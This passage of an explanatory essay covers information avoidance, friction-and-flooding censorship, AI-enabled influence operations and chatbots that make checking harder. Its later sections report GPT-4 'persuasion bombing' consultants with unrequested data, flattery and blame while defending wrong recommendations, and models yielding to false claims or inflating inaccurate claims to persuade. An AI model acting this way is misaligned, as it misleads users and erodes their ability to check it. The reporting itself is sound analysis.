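In the same study, people's answers to a questionnaire didn't always match their choices, so asking people what they want may be unreliable. Of 25 people who had given up money to avoid a test, 60% said they would like to know whether they had herpes. Among the 33 people in the whole sample who said they wouldn't, the most common reason was unnecessary stress (64%). But a third worried that other people would find out, and a fifth worried about insurers. Those two worries are reasons to keep a result secret, and someone could have them without minding knowing the result.

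Outside the laboratory, fear also explains only part of information avoidance. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never returned for the result. Of those who never returned, 23%, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they had been afraid to hear it.

People avoid news about themselves as well as news about their health. Eil and Rao (2011), whose experiment Golman and colleagues summarise, gave some participants an IQ test and had others rated for attractiveness by fellow participants. Everyone received a private hint about their likely result. People whose hint was worse than they had expected were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to see it. One discouraging hint may therefore be enough to end an inquiry. The hints reflected real scores, though, so people who got bad hints may also have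 differed in other ways from those who got good ones.

Brock and Balloun (1967) studied a situation closer to reading a long-winded answer. According to Golman and colleagues, Brock and Balloun played recorded speeches masked by static, which listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. In four experiments, smokers worked harder to clear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one asserting it, and non-smokers did the opposite. Results for religion were weaker. People who reported frequent prayer cleared less static from a speech against Christianity, but the difference was reliable in only three of the four experiments.

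Pressing the button took effort, but laziness can't explain why smokers and non-smokers left the static on during different speeches. The static covered both speeches, and each group let it block mainly the one it didn't want to hear. So an obstacle to hearing both sides can work like an obstacle to hearing only one. A chatbot that was equally tedious about both sides of a question might likewise protect whatever each user already preferred to think, even if nobody had slanted it.

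The example of the investor with the unopened account comes from research on what economists call the ostrich effect. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that people logged in to their retirement accounts more often when the market had risen. Sicherman and colleagues (2016) followed a very large sample of American investors through 2007 and 2008 and found the same habit in the same people in both years, although the market was very different. Investors with more money at stake were more likely to avoid looking, which is the opposite of what the bare decision rule predicts. After a good week, people logged in repeatedly even at weekends, when nothing in an account can change. Golman and colleagues compare this to a child shaking a full piggy bank.

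### Could someone else strengthen the motive?

In all these cases, people already had their own reasons for not looking. For the hypothesis to hold, a chatbot, or whoever runs it, must also be able to strengthen those reasons.

Fear of bad news looks like the easiest motive to manipulate. In a model by the economist Botond Kőszegi, the more serious a disease is, the less willing people are to seek a diagnosis, but they don't avoid diagnosis when doctors can fully treat the disease. The herpes results fit this model, as does a finding that women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are stable or fading.

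But more fear doesn't always produce more avoidance. Ganguly and Tasoff also asked people about tests for two imaginary diseases. People rated their fear of one at 6.1 on a seven-point scale and of the other at 4.4, but 15% would have avoided the test for the more frightening disease and 16% the test for the milder one. Nobody would receive a real result, so this is weaker evidence than the blood tests provide. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot could drive people away from a subject just by making it sound alarming.

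The two researchers also tried to change people's mood. Before participants chose whether to be tested for herpes, half watched a comedy routine by Robin Williams and half watched footage of a national park in Alaska. The comedy made no clear difference to who avoided the tests. It also barely improved anyone's mood, so little can be inferred from the experiment about what a stronger influence would do.

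Hopelessness had a much larger effect. Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004) described genetic tests to people and varied how common the condition was, how accurate the test was and whether treatment existed. Only treatment made much difference, with 80% to 93% of people willing to be tested when it existed and 33% to 47% when it didn't. Someone who wanted fewer people to look into a polluted river might therefore do better to insist that nobody can clean it than to describe the pollution in frightening detail.

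Dread may not explain this result. A test for an untreatable disease is also less useful, so the value of inquiry falls whether or not d rises. The difference hardly matters for the hypothesis, since people look less either way. The result supports the opposing case equally well, because a chatbot that tells a worried person what they could do about a bad test result may make them more willing to find out.

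Distraction also increased information avoidance in one experiment that Golman and colleagues cite. Falk and Zimmermann (2016) gave people the chance to learn whether they were about to receive electric shocks. More of them preferred not to know when they could play a quiz game in the meantime, even though the shocks were no more frightening. A chatbot that always offered a more pleasant topic might similarly make people less inclined to learn about a gloomy one.

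People also avoid information to protect a belief, even when the information isn't frightening. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2000) gave managers from German firms a case about a company that might relocate, with as many arguments for the move as against it. Each manager made a decision alone, then joined a group of five. Each group could request up to five more arguments on each side, which everyone would have to read. All the groups requested more arguments for the majority's choice than against it. The imbalance was greatest when all five agreed, smaller with one dissenter and smallest with two. Golman and colleagues point out that the information was free but took effort to read, which gave the managers an excuse to be selective.

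People protect even beliefs they have little basis for. Scherer, Windschitl and Smith (2013) asked students which of two artworks other students would prefer. Some saw the pictures, while others saw only the labels A and B. Participants could then read other students' comments, and they favoured comments that praised the work they had picked. Those who had chosen from the labels alone did this just as much as those who had seen the pictures.

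So another person can set off this kind of selectivity by getting someone to commit to an answer early, or by surrounding them with agreement. A chatbot could do both by asking users for their opinion before giving any evidence, then agreeing with whatever they said. It could also disagree, and in the German experiment a single dissenter was enough to make the group's reading more balanced. But the managers' dissenters were colleagues in the same group, and people may find it easier to ignore a machine.

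The remaining motive is to avoid an obligation to act. Golman and colleagues give the example of prosperous people who stay away from poor neighbourhoods, where they might feel guilty and obliged to give. Researchers who study this "wilful ignorance" mostly use versions of a game by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007). A person chooses between two options, one of which pays them slightly more. Their choice also affects someone else's payment, but they find out how only if they click a button. A comparison group sees the effect on the other person from the start.

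*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in such experiments. When people could easily get the information but weren't shown it automatically, 40% chose not to look at it, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it. Vu and colleagues also found signs that people used their ignorance as an excuse to behave selfishly while still thinking well of themselves.

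The experimenters changed people's choices by putting a fact one click away instead of on the screen, without persuading them of anything. A company could do much the same with an AI shopping assistant that described the working conditions behind a product only when a customer asked. The effect probably depends on people not wanting to face the fact, since one click would hardly stop them from learning something they wanted to know. These games also involve small sums and strangers, so people might be more willing to look when the consequences fall on someone they know.

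Moral pressure might strengthen the motive. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu suggests that heavily moralistic language threatens people's self-image and so encourages wilful ignorance, but says researchers still need to test this systematically. If Vu is right, a chatbot that lectured its users about meat or air travel could make them less willing to read about either, even if its developers intended the opposite.

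### Avoiding the news

The experiments show that avoidance exists, but not how common it is in ordinary life. The best figures are for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025), 40% of about 97,000 people surveyed in 48 markets said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. The share ranged from 11% in Japan to 63% in Bulgaria.

People who avoided the news at least occasionally could choose several reasons for doing so from a list. The right-hand column shows which part of the decision rule each reason most resembles.

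| Reason for avoiding news | Share choosing it | Part of the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad effect on mood | 39% | Unpleasantness (d) |
| Worn out by the amount | 31% | Effort (a) |
| Too much about war and conflict | 30% | Probably unpleasantness |
| Too much about politics | 29% | Unclear |
| Nothing I can do with the information | 20% | Low stake (S) |
| Leads to arguments I'd rather avoid | 18% | Unpleasantness |
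| Not relevant to my life | 18% | Low stake |
| Too hard to understand | 9% | Effort |

Golman and colleagues wouldn't count several of these reasons as avoidance. For example, someone worn out by the amount of news might happily read a shorter version. Still, the mix of reasons suggests that unpleasantness puts off at least as many people as difficulty does, so research on effort alone would miss much of what keeps people from the news.

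In an overview of the same survey, the Reuters Institute distinguishes people who avoid news consistently, usually because it doesn't interest them, from selective avoiders, who feel overloaded and protect themselves by avoiding news at certain times or on certain subjects. The hypothesis applies mainly to selective avoiders. Like Downs's voter, someone who never follows the news already does little inquiry that could be deterred.

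None of this shows that anybody caused the avoidance. People can report that the news depresses them, but they can't say whether they would feel differently if editors had covered the same war in another way, or if there had been no war. The rise since 2017 could also have several causes. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that the share of people who felt worn out by the amount of news grew from 28% in 2019 to 39% in 2024, and that the Reuters Institute suggested smartphones, notifications and social media feeds as possible reasons. The pandemic and the wars of those years are also reasonable guesses. To separate the effects of these causes, researchers would have to change what some randomly chosen people see and then record what they read.

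Chatbots can't have had much direct effect by then. ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot for news in the 2025 survey, and only 4% of people had used it for news in the previous week. Chatbots could have contributed indirectly by filling feeds with text, but the survey doesn't measure that.

Some of the survey's findings could also support the opposing case. Of eight ways news organisations might use AI, people were most interested in summaries that are quicker to read (27%). More people expected AI to make news easier to understand than harder. A selective avoider who couldn't bear to look at photographs of a war might accept a calm three-sentence summary of it, which would take less effort and be less unpleasant. But people expected even more strongly that AI would make news cheaper to produce, and the Reuters Institute warns that this could add to the overload.

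### When not looking is the better choice

Inquiring less isn't always bad for people. Golman and colleagues argue that the pleasure or pain people get from their beliefs is a legitimate part of their welfare. Someone at risk of an incurable genetic disease may live happily for years without knowing whether they carry it. Ignorance can even improve decisions and performance. Investors who don't look at their losses are less likely to sell in a panic, and a student with exam nerves may do worse after seeing a bad practice score.

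The case is weaker when people could have used the information. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disorder, never take the test. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that untested people make the same life decisions as people who know they don't carry the disease, and very different ones from people who know they do. Some of them will therefore develop the disease without having planned for it.

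Ignorance also doesn't reliably spare people distress. Smith and colleagues (2009) followed patients after bowel surgery that left them with an artificial opening. Six months later, those who knew the operation was permanent were about as happy as the general population, while those who might have it reversed had become steadily more miserable. The comparison suggests that people adapt to bad news more easily than to not knowing, although these patients weren't avoiding information.

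Avoiding information may also harm other people. A person who never collects an HIV test result can infect a partner, and a teacher who never reads the course ratings spares their own feelings but can harm their students. The same is usually true of public questions. Someone who stops reading about a war feels better at once, but if they vote worse as a result, the harm falls almost entirely on others.

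The argument that avoidance can serve a person's interests also assumes that the unpleasantness comes from the subject itself. If a chatbot's operator made the subject more unpleasant than it needed to be, users who turned away would be better off than if they had endured the added discomfort, but worse off than if the operator had not added it.

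## Friction and flooding at the scale of a population

Governments were raising the cost of inquiry for whole populations long before chatbots existed. The best-studied case is China, where censors block many foreign news sites but leave ways around the block that are cheap and rarely get ordinary users into trouble. Few people use them, but small obstacles don't seem to be the only reason. When two economists gave students in Beijing a free way around the block, almost none of them used it to read the news. Low use is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that small obstacles keep a very large population from information.

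### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. A government that relies on fear forbids people to publish or read something and punishes those who do. Friction leaves the material available but puts small obstacles in the way, so that, for example, a website loads slowly or a post disappears before most people see it. Flooding surrounds the material with so much else to read that people miss it. In *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), Roberts argues that fear is not the main thing that stops information spreading in China. Her later book, *Censored*, compares Chinese censorship to a tax on information, because it adds time, expense and annoyance to getting it.

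A government has several reasons to make information harder to reach instead of banning it. One is that a ban tells people there is something to hide. Roberts gave another in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, where she said that most internet users are impatient, so making one thing slightly harder to reach and another slightly easier can have a big effect on what they read. Also, the few people determined enough to get past a partial barrier lose touch with everyone else, and the government can monitor them more easily.

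People may not even notice friction. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China. The government blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong search site and let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail. Most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed that summer had moved to Chinese services, and many did not know that the government was behind the slow speeds. A minority knew and put up with the delays as a form of protest. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013, though some observers thought it was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu.

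### What a visible ban does

In the summer of 2013, Roberts tested whether visible censorship frightens readers away. In the experiment, 150 students at two Chinese universities had five minutes to read whatever interested them from a list of blog posts. The posts covered four sensitive subjects: protests against chemical plants, protests in Hong Kong, a criminal case involving an official's son, and the chance of an economic crisis. The students knew that someone was recording their clicks. When some of them first opened a post on one randomly chosen subject, they got the error page that Chinese sites show in place of deleted posts.

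Students who got the error page were more likely than students who could read the first post to choose another on the same subject next, and they opened more posts on that subject overall. They also wanted less government censorship.

The effect was strongest among the two thirds who recognised the page as censorship. Roberts found no clear effect among those who blamed a technical fault or the blogger, though that group was small. This suggests but doesn't establish that people weren't still curious simply because they hadn't read anything yet. If that were the reason, it shouldn't have mattered why they thought the post was missing.

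Writers seem to react in a similar way. *Censored* compares similar social media users who wrote similar posts, where censors removed one user's post and left the other's. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the same subject and to complain about censorship.

If this carries over to chatbots, an operator who wanted people to drop a subject would do better to have the chatbot answer slowly or vaguely than refuse to discuss it. Users would recognize a refusal as a block, like the error page, but a slow or vague answer could be mistaken for a technical fault, as Gmail's problems could in 2010.

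### What small obstacles do

Deleting posts creates friction, because censors usually take hours or a day to reach a post and miss some altogether. Roberts studied online discussion of 120 Tibetans who set themselves on fire in China between 2011 and 2013, most of whom died. Censors removed about 80% of the posts, but they worked more slowly at weekends, when fewer were on duty. The protests were equally likely on any day of the week, but those at weekends set off longer runs of posts. Roberts collected the posts before censors could delete them, so the difference isn't just due to more weekend posts surviving. People apparently wrote more when earlier posts stayed up longer.

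People also have more free time at weekends, which could explain part of the difference. A second analysis avoids that problem. In July 2012, thousands of people protested against a copper plant in one Chinese city and a waste-water pipeline in another, and censors reacted faster in some parts of the country than in others. Roberts compared cities from one day to the next, controlling for the number of posts in each city the day before and for lasting differences between cities. People wrote fewer new posts the day after censors removed a larger share of their city's posts.

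These results measure how much people write, which is a rough guide to how much they find out. A 2015 survey of Chinese city-dwellers, which Roberts analyses in *Censored*, measures inquiry more directly. Only 60% of respondents had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the firewall (the system that blocks foreign sites) existed and could be bypassed. Just 5% of all respondents had ever bypassed it, about one in six of those who knew it could be done. Those who knew but had never done it mostly cited inconvenience, not knowing how or having no reason to, rather than fear.

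Roberts heard the same from the students in the error-page experiment. Only 8% said they frequently got round the firewall. Most of the others said it was "too annoying" to do so, and just five blamed government regulation. Many also asked what useful information there was on the other side.

The last answer differs from the others because someone who sees no reason to look is reporting a low value of inquiry, whereas annoyance is part of the cost, c, in the decision rule. Stated costs can also be excuses, as Golman and colleagues warned about medical tests, so people may call something "too annoying" when they don't much want it.

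People do make the effort when they want information enough. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the outbreak led people to bypass the firewall and access blocked foreign news and political material. People looking for news of the virus could also come across unrelated censored subjects.

A sudden new obstacle can have the same result. When the government blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users learned to get round the firewall to keep using the app. According to *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018), the tools they used also gave them access to material that the government had censored for years. Friction therefore seems to work best on things people are not used to having. It would probably also work better if it increased gradually,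 since nobody would suddenly lose a favourite service.

### Eighteen months of free access

If inconvenience is what keeps people from reading blocked news, they should start reading it once the inconvenience is gone. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* with undergraduates at two universities in Beijing.

In November 2015, 1,807 students completed a 90-minute survey. The economists excluded 331 from the experiment because they already used software to get round the firewall, and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. One group of 313 received free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. A second group of 650 received the same access plus four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 received only the encouragement, and the remaining 185 students received neither. In April 2017, 1,372 of the original 1,807 students,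 including some of the existing software users, completed the final survey.

The free access came through one of the best tools on the market, worth $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself. Only 55% of the students who received access alone activated it, despite repeated reminders. Chen and Yang also gave 100 students a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week, so the students weren't just ignoring their messages.

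About a quarter of those who activated the tool hardly used it. The rest spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5% of these active users, or at most about 2% of the students who were offered only access, visited foreign news sites more than twice a week.

Fear doesn't explain this well. The students knew the software logged their browsing, but most used it at least once to look at pornography.

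The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and pointed out that these often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese outlets. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quiz questions by finding the answer through the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. One question asked what share of China's underground water was polluted. Students in this group who had activated the tool now spent 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

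The students kept reading after the payments ended. Those given both access and encouragement read an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than those given access alone, even counting students who never activated the tool. That is a small increase, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. The students read more in weeks when the paper carried more stories that the Chinese press had left out. They also spent more time on Wikipedia, which nobody had paid them to do. At the end, 23% paid to renew their access.

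The reading changed what students knew and thought. The final survey included seven questions about recent events that Chinese outlets hadn't covered, and students with both access and encouragement got 0.9 more of them right. They did no better on events that the domestic press had reported. On a scale from 0 to 10, their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower. They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, from a baseline of 21% among students who hadn't been reading foreign news. They were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

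The students' beliefs did not all become more accurate, either. For example, they expected the Chinese stock market to end 2017 lower than it did, and their forecasts of American growth were further from the past rate than other students' were. Chen and Yang claim only that the students came to resemble those who had already been paying for access, not that they moved towards the truth.

The group that received encouragement without access helps to rule out the possibility that students told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. This group saw the same newsletters and quizzes but couldn't open the blocked sites, and their answers barely differed from those of students who received nothing.

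This experiment is the best field evidence for the third link in the hypothesis, that a population which seeks less information ends up with different views. It got people to seek more information rather than less, but a few minutes a week changed their views considerably. But those views were mostly about a government that had censored what they could read, so the effect might be smaller on subjects where nobody has hidden anything.

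### Too costly, or not worth having?

The experiment gives much less support to the claim that inconvenience was holding people back. Chen and Yang removed nearly all the inconvenience Roberts's students had complained about, but almost nobody read the news.

Chen and Yang think the main reason was that students underestimated what they would find. In the first survey, students rated how much they would learn from a foreign outlet's report after reading a domestic one. Those who already paid for access gave higher ratings than the rest. Ratings rose among students given access and encouragement but stayed low among those given neither. In the decision rule, the students' expected q was too low, so the value of looking was close to zero and removing the cost made little difference.

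The cost still mattered for other purposes. About 40% of the students given access alone became active users, and most of them had presumably wanted Google or YouTube, but not enough to pay for it. Hardly any had wanted foreign news but been put off by the cost.

The students also still had to get used to an unfamiliar newspaper, and Chen and Yang acknowledge that a first visit might take considerable mental effort that later visits don't. They can't rule out habit, or the possibility that some students had merely been putting off the set-up. But habit alone wouldn't necessarily have raised students' opinion of what foreign outlets had to offer.

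The two explanations can also be connected. Chen and Yang compare the students to a gambler facing a slot machine with unknown odds. A gambler who thinks the odds are bad never plays, and so never finds out that they are good. By keeping students from trying foreign news, years of blocking could have caused the low expectations that persisted once access was free. State propaganda about Western media could also have caused them, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

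This matters for how long the effects of making inquiry harder would last. If a chatbot made a subject tedious for a month, people would presumably return to it when the tedium stopped. After several years, some of them might have concluded that there was nothing to learn, and a better chatbot alone wouldn't bring them back. But students who had never thought of reading the *New York Times* were like Downs's voter, and a firewall deterred little inquiry among them.

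Yang concluded in an interview with the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look." The newsletters in the experiment did tell students where to look, but the students started reading only when they could earn $2.50.

News also spread between roommates. If a student was actively reading foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simple model of the student population, which used this rate, free access alone left most students uninformed, even if many more of them received it. Free access with encouragement for everyone produced enough readers to inform the whole population.

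### From paid commenters to cheap text

Flooding takes a lot of material, but governments can do it without a firewall. *Censored* describes how the Chinese authorities tell news outlets which stories to cover and pay commenters to write millions of posts a year. Leaked emails from one local propaganda office show that the aim was to keep debates from starting rather than to win them. Some of the posts didn't praise the government and were about unrelated subjects.

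Flooding can work when friction fails. During a crisis, people will put up with a slow connection to find out what is happening, but they may still spend the evening on whatever is at the top of the page. Friction makes one kind of information harder to get, whereas this sort of flooding makes the alternatives easier to get. People behaved similarly in the experiment where they preferred not to know about an electric shock when they had a quiz to play.

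Language models remove most of the labour of writing posts, so a single operator can now produce as many as a large staff of paid commenters. This could reduce inquiry in two ways.

Machine-written filler could make a search longer. Suppose there are ten web pages on a subject, only one contains the fact a person needs, and they open pages in random order for two minutes each. On average, they will find it after five and a half pages, or 11 minutes. If someone adds 90 pages of filler, the average rises to about 50 pages, or an hour and 41 minutes, and few people would search for that long.

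Flooding could also crowd out information that people would otherwise come across without searching. Someone who reads 20 posts a day on a site where two in every hundred are about a polluted river will see one about the river every two or three days. If a campaign adds 300 cheerful posts about local sport for every hundred existing posts, that person will see one about the river every ten days, even though nobody has deleted anything and every post about sport may be true.

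Both examples assume that people see pages and posts at random, but search engines and social media sites rank what they show. If a search engine still puts the useful page among its first ten results, the search takes about 11 minutes however much filler exists further down. So the amount of text matters less than whether it appears where people look. A chatbot that reads a hundred pages and picks out the useful one could even undo the damage.

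### Volume without reach

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, regularly publishes accounts of propaganda campaigns that have used its models. These accounts suggest that getting text to an audience is still harder than producing it. Michigan Public (2024) quoted OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo as saying that AI helped such campaigns produce more material and translate it better, but didn't solve the problem of distribution.

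The pattern was similar two years later. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Those comments, the part of the campaign that most resembles flooding, got few likes, views or replies.

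The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local hires did much of the centre's published research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 for severity, the first it had disrupted at that level.

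In both campaigns, the material that spread did so through an institution or publication that people might take seriously. A few convincing fakes did more than batches of comments. OpenAI said that the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, but that AI had made some of the work easier. Another Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026 had built an elaborate website of copied academic work but still seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

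This is fair evidence against the fear that text that is easy to produce automatically influences people, but it is weaker evidence about flooding. Likes and replies show whether people engaged with a post, but a post can push another one down the page without anyone liking it. To detect flooding, researchers would need to measure whether people saw less of something else. The Russian and Iranian operators wanted people to believe particular stories and weren't obviously trying to bury anything. And OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches.

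A case reported in February 2026 is closer to Roberts's subject. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was making a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. If the effort was still resource-intensive, AI-generated text had evidently not replaced the people and money behind it.

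### When anything could be fake

Fakes might discourage inquiry even if hardly anyone sees one. Once people know that AI can produce a convincing video, a politician filmed taking a bribe can say the video is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

How much a video changes people's beliefs depends on how common they think fakes are. Suppose someone thinks a bribery allegation against a politician has a 50% chance of being true, and that a real video would come out in half of true cases. Seeing a video makes them 98% sure the politician is guilty if they believe a fake would appear in 1% of false cases, but only 67% sure if they believe one would appear in 25%.

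Looking for a video also becomes less useful. In the first case, finding out whether one exists raises the person's chance of judging the allegation correctly from 50% to about 75%, and in the second only to about 63%. This lever, lowering the q that people expect, halves the value of inquiry even though the video is genuine in both cases and equally hard to find.

People may well overestimate the danger of misinformation. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research showing that internet users encounter it less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is relatively high. A model wouldn't have to produce many fakes to cause this concern, since stories about fakes could be enough.

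But an experiment with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large, respected German newspaper, suggests that doubt can also send people towards good information. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the newspaper to give readers one of two short quizzes in February and March 2025. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which of them AI had generated. Readers got only 28% of the answers right. The other asked where similar pictures had been taken, and readers got 88% right. Nearly all of the 17,199 participants were subscribers.

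The quiz about AI made readers more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in every news source, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The drop in trust was 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and 0.05 in the 2026 presentation by Campante and colleagues.

Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The researchers tracked about 6,000 of them on its website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited about 2.5% more often than those who had taken the other quiz, and the average difference over two weeks was about 1.5%. After five months, the AI quiz group was also about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. Both groups had taken a quiz from the newspaper, so a reminder that it existed can't explain the difference.

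Under the decision rule, people could trust a good newspaper less and still read it more. When people become aware of fakes, they expect less from a good newspaper (q), but they also become less confident in what they would believe without one (m). If q falls from 0.90 to 0.85 while m falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.25, and looking becomes more worthwhile. Campante and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which fakes make every source less reliable but do less harm to sources that can check what they publish.

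That is evidence against the idea that a flood of fakes makes people stop looking. An ordinary survey of trust would have been misleading, because it would have recorded the loss of confidence but not the extra reading.

This may not apply to people without a source they trust. These readers rated their trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at about 2.9 out of 3, so they had a source to turn to when they began to doubt others. The students in Beijing didn't have that trust in the foreign press, and they didn't turn to it even when they had free access. Among the German readers, the extra visits came from people who already visited the site often, about 11 times a day on average. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, didn't visit any more than before.

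Visits to one newspaper also don't measure inquiry as a whole. Readers might have spent less time on other sources, or gone to the site for reassurance rather than to check anything. The worry doesn't seem to last either, since a survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation. The registration for a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes sending about 50,000 of the paper's subscribers an article on how to spot fake videos, while equally large groups received a link to an ordinary story or no email. The trial's main outcomes are again browsing on the paper's site and subscriptions, so it won't show whether people who learn to doubt what they see also check more of it elsewhere.

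## Conversations that make checking harder

When readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* grew more worried about fakes, they had a trusted newspaper to turn to. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may just ask the chatbot whether it is sure, since that takes less effort than looking elsewhere. If the chatbot admits a mistake, asking has taken only a few seconds. But if it repeats its answer and adds a page of new figures, the person has more to check than before.

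### Consultants who pushed back

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants questioned GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the exercise, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion, and classified the tactics in its replies.

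The replies escalated in three stages, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". At first they added statistics in support of the original recommendation. If a consultant kept questioning it, the tone became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After still more questions, the replies included a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. One reply contained both an apology for the confusion and a claim that the consultant had caused it by providing no financial data.

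MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the tactics included flooding users with "large volumes of unrequested data and analyses" that could overwhelm them. A consultant who questions one figure and gets ten more in reply has to check at least some of the new ones to settle the original doubt. Each further question therefore takes more work to follow up, and it also seems less worth asking because the recommendation never changes.

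Randazzo told Walsh that people may accept an answer because it has persuaded them or because they are "just simply beaten down enough". The difference matters to the hypothesis because a worn-down consultant could submit the recommendation without believing it. The two can't be told apart from a log of prompts, since the person stops asking in both cases. The researchers would have had to ask the consultants privately how confident they were, or see whether they went back to the data when they got the chance. Short tasks don't tire people much, so a beaten-down consultant had probably decided that more questions were pointless rather than run out of energy.

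The study has other weaknesses as evidence about chatbots in general. It didn't randomly assign some consultants to a model that gave short replies, so it isn't clear that the volume of data changed what anyone did. The consultants may also have wanted some of the extra material, since asking a model to justify a recommendation means asking for more information. The researchers say that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong, but choosing a brand to invest in is partly a matter of judgement, so it can be hard to tell an unjustified defence from a reasonable defence of a reasonable answer.

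Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants, so the 72 who tried to validate the advice may also have been an unusually sceptical minority.

The model is also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with a leading model from 2026. The nearest comparison suggests that models differ a lot in how they respond to pressure. University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes tests of seven models, the newest of which was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. When the researchers gave the models a second chance, four of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time, so asking those four again was an easy and effective check.

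Other models had the opposite fault from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse a false statement that the user kept repeating, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement within one conversation. This also makes questioning less useful, because the answer a person ends up with depends on when they stop asking.

Even a very stubborn chatbot can only make checking harder for people who check by questioning it. Walsh advises companies to have employees check facts outside the chat and to run separate AI "judges" that criticise the first model's output. If the judges are any good, they make checking easier than it was before anyone used AI.

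### Information density

Much larger experiments have measured how the amount of information in a conversation relates to its persuasiveness. They randomly assigned what people encountered, but didn't study people who were trying to check an answer.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large evaluations in which AISI tested how well 19 models could change British adults' beliefs. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or just to be as persuasive as possible.

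An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the instruction to be persuasive. The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the model versions they tested.

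As the conversations became more persuasive, they also tended to become less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, whereas the average combination produced 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. By that estimate, the most persuasive combinations produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average combination.

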